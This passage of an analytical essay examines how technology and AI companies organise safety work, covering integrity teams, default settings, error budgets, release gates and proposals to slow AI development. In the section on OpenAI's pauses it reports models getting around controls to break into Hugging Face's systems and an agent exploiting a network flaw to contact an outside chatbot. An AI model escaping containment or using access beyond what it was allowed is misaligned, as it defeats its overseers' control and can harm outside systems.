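Facebook's policy staff, who dealt with politicians, could also block a model. The former researcher said they once stopped a detector of medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more than liberals. If 600 of 10,000 conservative posts and 200 of 10,000 liberal posts were false, even a perfect detector would have to ignore 400 of the false conservative posts to flag the same number from each group without flagging true posts. A spokesperson for the policy team denied a pattern of such interference and said journalists had mischaracterised individual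 cases.

Even a change that the integrity team managed to launch could have little effect, because other teams' work worked against it. In an October 2019 report, an employee pointed out that the ranking system amplified some posts hundreds of times. If the system multiplied a post's reach by 300, cutting that reach by 90 percent would still leave it 30 times as high as without amplification. The employee worried that the news feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams.

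### Facebook's reply and the limits of the documents

Facebook had other reasons to reject some proposals. Integrity staff wanted to demote "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author, because these spread a lot of misinformation. Haugen said Facebook refused because it would have lost content. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, told Bloomberg that the company did demote such posts, but sparingly, because doing so also suppresses harmless ones. A product manager could raise that objection in good faith. Osborne also denied that Facebook encouraged bad content, and said its teams had to balance safety against free expression.

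Facebook's integrity staff won some arguments. The company once gave an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. By 2019, its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and abuse, and the company eventually cut the weight to zero, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*.

A former integrity employee warned in the same article against reading too much into the leaked documents. Many are posts on Facebook's internal network, written off the cuff by people who took no part in the decisions they discussed. Nobody has published a full list of integrity proposals, so Haugen's documents also can't show how often Facebook accepted them. Still, several accounts agree. CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* reports that an integrity researcher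 complained in an August 2020 resignation letter that decision makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising measures on several occasions.

Facebook disbanded its Civic Integrity team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and moved its work into a larger central team. Former employees cited by Nieman Lab said management had grown tired of Civic Integrity's criticism. If they were right, the team was disbanded partly because of its independence.

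### Who chooses the default setting

Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder shows how much the use of a safety feature depends on whether it is on by default, a decision its designers may not control. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on safety at Instagram, testified in August 2026 that Meta had rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on by default because of its core metrics. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only about two teenagers in a thousand used the reminder. If Instagram had turned it on for everyone and only a quarter had kept it, 250 in a thousand would have used it, 125 times as many and far more than better wording could have achieved.

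Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, admitted at the same trial that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" if such tools were off by default, SBS reported. Arturo Béjar called the reminder "a feature that's designed to fail". The reminder has been on by default for teenagers since Meta launched separate teen accounts in 2024. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected in court to the focus on one feature out of many, Fortune (2026) reported.

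A similar dispute concerned whether to make teenagers' accounts private by default. By 2020, Instagram's growth team had estimated that the change would lose the platform 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project's (2025) summary of a court filing against Meta. Meta said the filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" (KSL, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*). If the estimate is accurate, safety staff were arguing against a specific estimate of lost users, and would have needed an equally concrete figure for the harm that strangers do to children with public accounts.

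A company could avoid some of these disputes by giving safety staff control over the default settings of features that protect children. Product managers could appeal to a senior executive, who would have to give written reasons. At present, safety staff usually have to make the appeal.

### The case for moving specialists into product teams

A specialist who works with the product team every day can influence the choice of training data while it is still easy to change. The responsible AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often received requests for an ethics review only after a team had trained its model. An embedded specialist also learns how the product works, and her colleagues may listen to her more readily than to a stranger from headquarters.

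Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, told Hao that the company created a dedicated team when a problem was important, urgent and poorly understood. He said product teams would take on more of the work as the field matured, though a central team would still have to keep up with research. When Hao asked why no team had the job of editing recommendation models to reduce misinformation, a spokesperson said the work belonged to many teams because Facebook didn't operate through a single one. Spreading a job across teams can get each of them to do part of it, but it can also leave no team required to do it.

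Not every responsible AI job suits a product team. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, studied 79 job advertisements from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They identified seven occupations:

- engineers, who build tools to monitor problems such as bias
- data scientists, who test models for fairness and transparency
- technical researchers
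- researchers in policy, design or social science
- managers, who bring responsible practices into product development
- directors, who set the company's strategy
- policy analysts, who interpret laws and rules

A company with 40 product teams would need 280 people to put one of each kind of specialist in every team. It makes more sense to embed the engineers and data scientists and have all the teams share the researchers and policy analysts. Small companies may not be able to afford even that, and Rismani and Moon note that such companies often rely on public guidance or outside consultants.

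Microsoft argued for embedding when it cut its ethics and society team. The team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft reduced it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president, told staff that the work was "evolving" towards the individual product teams. He also said that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, according to a recording cited in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023.

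The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for AI principles across that office and the product teams. It may therefore have had more people on this work after closing the ethics and society team than when that team was at its largest. But a former member of the team told Platformer that product staff often read the office's principles and didn't know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them.

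The team hadn't had much power as a separate group either. It warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could copy living artists' styles, and it proposed blocking the artists' names. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without this block or the team's other main proposal, a marketplace for artists' work. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.

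A company can tell whether it has moved safety work or cut it by counting the hours specialists spend on it. If 30 specialists worked full time on reducing harm before they joined product teams, and a year later spend only 40 percent of their time on it, the company has lost the equivalent of 18 full-time specialists. This could happen without anyone deciding to cut the work, because each product manager might have had a good reason to borrow a specialist for a launch.

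To slow this drift, a separate safety manager could write the embedded specialist's review, using comments from the product team. Having two bosses who want different things is unpleasant, but the specialist's rating would no longer depend on the person whose launch she might delay. The safety manager should also control her transfer to other work.

### Volunteer champions

Champions are the cheapest arrangement and can reach teams that would never get a specialist. If 100 engineers each spend a tenth of a 40-hour week on security, the company gets 400 hours a week, as much as ten full-time specialists would provide. The arrangement seems to cost nothing because the product teams' budgets pay for that time.

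However, a champion in a team of ten has only four hours a week for this work. Spending half an hour on each colleague's riskiest change would take four and a half hours, leaving no time to train anyone or investigate faults. Unless her manager reduces her other goals, she will have to work longer or do less well at her main job, on which her rating depends.

Mohammad Tahaei, Alisa Frik and Kami Vaniea interviewed 12 privacy champions for *Privacy Champions in Software Teams* (2021). The champions described conflicts with other priorities, a poor privacy culture and unclear measures for evaluating privacy work. They relied on informal conversations, written guidance and support from management, and found code reviews and practical training more useful than general awareness courses. The study is small and covers people who already cared about privacy, so it can't show whether teams with champions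 cause less harm. Its findings on priorities and measures resemble what Rakova and colleagues heard about responsible AI volunteers, who struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews.

A company that wants to keep its champions should write the four hours into their goals and have a central specialist describe their work to their managers before calibration. It should also limit what it asks of them. Champions can notice a password stored in code or remind colleagues to delete personal data, but they shouldn't have to tell their own managers, alone and in their spare time, that the team's main product is unsafe.

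### How long separate teams last

Several of the best-known separate teams lasted only a few years.

| Team | When it ended | What happened to the work or its leader |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Civic Integrity | December 2020 | The work moved to a central integrity team |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Microsoft pointed to its product teams and Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Most staff moved to generative AI products |
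| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Other research teams took over the work |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Other teams absorbed it |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Its leader became chief futurist |

This list includes only teams whose closure made the news, so it makes such teams look more fragile than they are. Technology companies also reorganise their product teams often. Meta's Responsible AI team lasted about five and a half years, counting from when it had five people, which is a fairly long time for a team at a technology company. A researcher would need to know how long every team at a company lasted to tell whether safety teams close sooner than others.

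Closing a safety team can do more damage than closing a product team. A company that ends a product no longer needs the people who built it, but the danger from its models continues after a safety team is gone. Other employees may also take the closure as a sign that safety is a poor career.

### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Gan (2026) records in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the company pledged to give the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team needed the pledge because it tested its ideas by training and running models, and other researchers wanted the same chips.

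The promise is smaller than it sounds because it covers 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power "to date", not 20 percent of each year's total. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its total every year. The promised 20 units would be 5 percent of the total after two years and 1.25 percent after four.

The team doesn't seem to have received even the smaller amount. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. The company dissolved the team about ten months into the four-year period.

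A better promise would state the share for each quarter and let somebody outside the research department check it. The checker would also need a definition of safety research. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable, and that some work does both. A company could meet a target by relabelling other work as safety research, such as experiments that make a model better at following instructions, which also makes it easier to sell. Scientists including Yoshua Bengio have called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and that figure would have the same problem.

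### OpenAI's departures in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure after the company put safety and research under one leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, and the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

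In a memo giving the company's reasons, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that it was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

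Chen's argument has force because a two-week safety test takes up a sixth of a twelve-week release cycle but half of a four-week one. As cycles shorten, staff who see the model only at the end will hold up a larger share of each cycle. If they can test early versions, they may finish in time. But Glaese now has to weigh research speed against safety herself. When separate leaders for research and safety disagree, the dispute reaches the chief executive or the board, whereas under a single leader they may never hear of it.

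Other senior people left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year; and Joshua Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment. Axios reports changes among OpenAI's commercial executives too, so the departures may partly reflect a wider reshuffle before a stock market listing. Quiñonero, who had led Facebook's Responsible AI team, later ran OpenAI's preparations for catastrophic risks. By 2025 he had given up that post to become an intern on a healthcare team.

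David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, resigned in October. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that frontier AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear plant and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken".

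Robinson objected most to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson has long experience of launches, but a resignation essay can't show how often his team's advice changed a release.

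### Matching the arrangement to the harm

Trial and error is a reasonable way to deal with harms that are common, visible and reversible. For these, embedded specialists are probably the best choice. Ana had to change the ranking model to reduce humiliating clips, and the engineer who fixed the accent problem had to retrain the speech model. Both changes would have been harder to make from another department. Their product teams should have a target for reducing the harm as well as for viewing time or accuracy, or the specialist will have no target to weigh against the launch date.

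Some harms span several products. A man who finds children through video recommendations may contact them by private message and ask for money through a payment service. Specialists embedded in the three product teams might each see only one harmless-looking part of this. A central team with access to all three products could connect the parts and build one detection tool instead of three. It would still need the product teams' agreement to use the tool, and Facebook's Responsible AI team had no such agreement for Fairness Flow.

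Volunteer champions are well suited to frequent faults that a colleague can fix in an afternoon, such as an image without a description for blind users. A company should automate checks for these faults where it can and use champions for the cases that need judgement.

A separate team should evaluate models for rare and irreversible harms, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. A product team could go for years without an incident and conclude that its specialist was too cautious. The evaluators need their own managers, reserved computing power and the right to see models during training, so that being separate doesn't delay their work. Some of their colleagues can build safeguards inside the research teams, but they shouldn't write the final risk assessment, because they would be judging their own work.

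## Release rules and the pressure to ship

A separate team's assessment offers little protection if the company can launch the model without it. A release gate, which is a compulsory check before launch, prevents this. Pay rules stay the same, but an engineer whose bonus depends on launches now has to do the work needed to pass the check before she can earn it.

In Ana's worked example, a pay rate of 0.8 for shipping led her to put 0.8 units of effort into shipping and none into prevention. Suppose her launches now count only if she has done at least 0.27 units of prevention. She does exactly 0.27 and ships 0.67, a split the company could otherwise get only by paying her 0.2 for each unit of prevention. The company could raise the requirement as far as 0.8, and she would then ship 0.4. Above 0.8, she would do better to stop launching.

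Ana has no reason to do more than the gate requires, so the result depends on a check that shows whether she did the work. If a ten-minute form is enough to pass, she will spend only ten minutes on prevention. The product manager Jae pointed out that engineers also need to know how to pass.

### Google's error budget

Google has long used a rule of this kind for reliability. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the company's teams for keeping services running, held that 100 percent is the wrong target for almost everything. As Google staff explain in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, each step closer to 100 percent costs far more than the last and slows a team down, while users gain less and less. A team therefore agrees on a lower target and treats the remainder as an error budget. For a target of 99.9 percent over 30 days, the budget is:

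**30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes of failure**

Once failures have used up the 43.2 minutes, the team stops releasing new features. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample version of this rule for an invented game service, counting failed requests instead of minutes. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks is allowed to fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts every release except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

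A release freeze can hurt a team more than a poor rating would. If traffic is steady, a single 50-minute outage of the whole game service exceeds the budget, and releases stay frozen until the outage is more than four weeks old. If an extra day of testing cuts the chance of such an outage from 10 to 5 percent, it prevents 1.4 days of freeze on average, so even an engineer who cares only about launches should run the test.

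Thurgood says one goal of the policy is to provide an incentive to balance reliability with features, but that the freeze isn't a punishment. It gives a team permission to work only on reliability when the data justify it. An engineer who wants to repair the tests can cite the budget figure instead of arguing with her product manager. Under the policy, a team must work on reliability if its own bug used up the budget, but may continue with features if the cause was a company-wide network fault.

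Google Cloud (2018) calls a full freeze a last resort and suggests milder steps first, such as explicitly agreeing to move some working time from features to reliability.

### Which harms can have a budget

Harm that occurs thousands of times a day can have a budget too. Suppose the video app's limit for humiliating clips is 0.07 percent of views. With a billion views a day, its budget for 30 days is 21 million harmful views. If a new ranking model raises the share to 0.10 percent, the app uses up the budget in 21 days, and the ranking engineers can't launch anything else for the rest of the month.

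The comparison with server failures is imperfect because a player can retry a failed request, but retrying doesn't undo a child's humiliation. The count is also less exact. If 150,000 labelled views give an estimate of 0.07 percent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.08 percent, so a team that had slightly exceeded its limit could reasonably dispute the freeze.

A single error budget can also hide failures concentrated in one group of users. Suppose a speech-recognition service is permitted 1,000 errors in a million requests. If speakers from one region make 10,000 of those requests, all 1,000 errors could fall on them, a failure rate of 10 percent, without triggering a release freeze. To prevent this, the company would need a separate budget for each large group of speakers.

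| Harm | Can the company count it in time? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription errors | Yes, for each accent separately | A budget |
| Humiliating clips | Yes, roughly, from labelled samples | A budget, plus immediate removal of the worst clips |
| Political misinformation | Only after people agree on what counts | A published definition first, then perhaps a budget |
| Help with making a biological weapon | No, because one case could be a catastrophe | A gate before release |

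For the disasters in the last row, a budget would take effect too late. A company that expected one in a thousand launches to cause such a disaster would count zero disasters and have a full budget until one happened. But some rare disasters have more frequent precursors, such as a model escaping its test environment. A company could set the budget for these precursors at zero, so that a single occurrence stops work.

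### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI came close to doing this in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave that incident as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

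OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after that announcement. It found that the model had reached the critical level and at first offered the strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. So the check affected which capabilities OpenAI released, and to whom, more than whether it released the model.

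The second pause began on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that an agent working on a search task found a flaw in the network settings of its training environment and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

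Together the pauses took about 25 days, or a seventh of a half-year. An engineer who had to report launches or finished experiments for that half-year lost a seventh of her time, whether or not she had anything to do with the faults. That gives her a reason to care about containment, but also to keep quiet about a small escape, just as a crew bonus gives factory workers a reason not to report minor injuries. Automatic monitoring helps, and in September it meant that nobody had to volunteer the news. A company that pauses should also tell managers not to lower anyone's rating for the lost weeks.

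### What a model must now pass

OpenAI published its current rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules divide a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review of it and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI requires first |
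|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet access | Several layers of isolation, and monitoring of all the model's output |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code | Tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and of how easily people can monitor it |
| Release | Many kinds of users, some of them hostile | More safety tests, a published report and, for the most capable models, outside testers |

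The review before staff use is the more unusual of the two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covered models the company had released, and covered internal use only in some cases. Engineers have reason to want a new model early, since it can write their code and run their experiments. If the model has to pass a review first, they can't use it until somebody has tested it, so the testers' work becomes useful to the whole research department.

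OpenAI also wants safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments. Unlike a test report, which lists results, a safety case has to explain why the results justify going ahead, so a reviewer can look for weak steps in the reasoning.

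However, OpenAI does not yet hold its models to that standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Documentation that falls short of a full case can still change incentives. If a training run can't continue without it, the engineer who gathers the evidence can name that run in her self-assessment, as the engineers who train the model do.

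### Who can overrule the gate

The strength of a release rule depends on who can override it. In Google's sample policy, the chief technology officer settles any dispute about the budget. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

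The leaders who can reject a recommendation are also responsible for revenue, the next round of investment and keeping up with competitors, and most of them hold shares. Sam Altman, who owned none in February, said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or withhold its most powerful systems until it can make a convincing safety case. The two pauses make this somewhat more credible. Even so, chief executives can point to customers and sales when they launch on time, but they may never learn whether a model they held back would have done any damage.

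The board committee has less to gain from a launch. Its members sit on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, although the foundation owns part of the company and so benefits when the company's value rises. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and asked people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

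Outsiders can't verify how often anyone overrides a release gate. OpenAI could publish the number of recommendations its leaders rejected each year, with the reasons they gave at the time. It already has a comparable rule for incidents. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

### When companies cut testing short

Earlier reports show how a company can keep its release checks but do less work on them. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

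The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster.

OpenAI's reply may be partly right, because automated tests can run a million questions through a model overnight. But these tests check for dangers people have already thought of, and the tester described capabilities that took people weeks to find. The November 2026 rules, as written, are clearly stricter than what these reports describe. However, the account in 日本時事新聞 mentions no minimum length for a test, and a review with a short deadline is open to the same pressure as before.

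Customers also push for looser safeguards after a release. Axios reported that as Anthropic prepared for its share offering, it updated its models partly because customers had complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions. The change may have improved the models without making them more dangerous. But if 990 of every 1,000 interventions were mistakes, removing 850 could let through anywhere from none to all ten of the harmful requests. The 85 percent figure doesn't show how many got through, so engineers who earned credit for it should also have had to report missed harmful requests.

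### Does speed conflict with safety?

Many software engineers doubt that releasing more slowly makes software more stable. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed thousands of software professionals a year for over a decade. It measures how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, how many releases fail and how quickly the team recovers. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim summarised the early results in *Accelerate* (2018), reporting that the fastest teams also tended to be the most stable.

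Small releases make faults easier to trace. Suppose each change has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault. A release that bundles 50 changes has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one, and engineers then have to search all 50 changes for the cause. A team that releases each change separately produces just as many faults but knows at once which change to undo. Good automated tests also let a team move quickly and catch more errors.

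Faster teams don't always have fewer failed releases. In DORA's 2024 report, 5 percent of releases failed in the fastest group of teams, 20 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and 40 percent in the slowest. The teams also rated themselves, and skilled engineers may be both fast and careful without one causing the other.

AI-assisted coding has weakened the link. The 2024 report estimated that a 25 percent rise in AI use was associated with 1.5 percent slower delivery and 7.2 percent lower stability. By 2025, teams that used more AI were delivering faster, but their releases were still less stable. Those surveys may already be out of date. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code.

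An error budget would limit the effect of more frequent changes without anyone having to rewrite it. According to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages. At that rate, a team that normally uses 60 percent of its budget would spend 42 points on failures from changes and 18 on other causes. If AI tools double the number of changes and the failure rate per change stays the same, the team uses 84 + 18 = 102 percent and has to stop releasing. It can then go faster only by making each change safer.

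DORA's surveys count a release as failed if it breaks the service or needs an urgent repair, so their results offer little evidence about most of the harms that concern Ana. The video app's team could release 20 times a day without a crash while the app spreads humiliating clips. Releasing quickly helps with such harm only if the team measures the harm and can reverse the change that caused it. Some harms, such as the theft of a model or the spread of instructions for a weapon, can't be undone.

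For frontier models, safety work does conflict with the pressure to ship. OpenAI lost about 25 days to its pauses. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such a delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Altman has said that OpenAI's shift towards safety will have a cost but will be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).

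### What a company loses by slowing down alone

A company with a strict gate has to compete with companies that don't have one. In Ana's example, the gate lowers her payoff from 0.32 to 0.29, so a rival without a gate could attract her unless her employer paid her slightly more. Customers who want the newest model can also switch in an afternoon. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so another company's decision could weaken OpenAI's gate.

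Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Whether the label fits depends on how much the companies have to fear from their own accidents. Suppose a company gains $60 billion if it and its rival both slow down, and $100 billion if it races ahead while its rival slows, but racing risks an accident that would cost it $200 billion. If the chance of an accident is below 20 percent, the company gains by breaking an agreement to slow down, so the agreement needs penalties. Above 20 percent, the company would rather keep the agreement as long as its rival does, so the two mainly need a way to check on each other.

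These calculations leave out harm to people outside the two companies, so a government might want a slowdown even when both would prefer to race.

Slowing down alone also seems to hurt a company less than AI companies' leaders sometimes suggest. When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which cites Reuters. The week before, they had dipped below the offer price of $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, but the six-week delay did not visibly frighten them. Some employees also don't prefer the faster company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was racing.

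Christiano believes that only national and international coordination can make the risk acceptable, but he also writes that developers can do a lot to improve matters on their own, including slowing down as necessary.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had over 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

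The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and stresses that it is about preparing for future coordination. Asking only for preparation made the letter easier to sign, especially for executives, because it committed their companies to nothing. By September, some signers had gone further. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

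The US government was unconvinced. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). His objection applies most strongly to a pause by the United States alone, but the letter asks for an international effort. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

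### A wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the general call into five principles for a law: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a government power to block dangerous training. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days.

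The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year, assuming each generation is needed to help build the next.

| Wait | If building a model takes 90 days | If building a model takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.7 |

At a pace of one generation every 90 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly matters. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, a 90-day wait would hold a company to fewer than four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 15. The rule therefore has the most effect when development is fastest and evaluators would have the least time to keep up.

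At present, each extra week that Mira, the risk evaluator, spends on a model may delay her colleagues by a week. If the law made them wait a fixed 60 days before using the model for AI research, she could test for all 60 without delaying them, and her manager would gain nothing by asking her to finish in ten. But the wait would not by itself delay a release to customers, so the pressure to finish tests quickly before a launch would remain.

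David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The criticism has some merit. If every company waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead, and a small developer would find resident evaluators and audits harder to afford than Anthropic would. But companies with the strongest models lose the most by waiting, and Anthropic is one of them.

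Other critics want more from Amodei. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic has also accepted 14 days while wanting 60 to 90 for everyone. That gap is easy to attack, though it fits Amodei's view that competition limits what one company can do alone.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show at a series of capability thresholds that their safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the statement, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Engineers could plan their work around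 a 60-day wait immediately, but they can't yet plan around these thresholds.

Nobody has shown that 60 days is the right length. Anthropic could help settle this by recording the day its evaluators find each serious fault in a new model, and by continuing to test after its own 14 days are over. If most faults appear in the first two weeks, the longer wait would add little. The capabilities the GPT-4 tester described took two months to find, so testers would have missed them in a 14-day wait and might only just have found them in a 60-day one.
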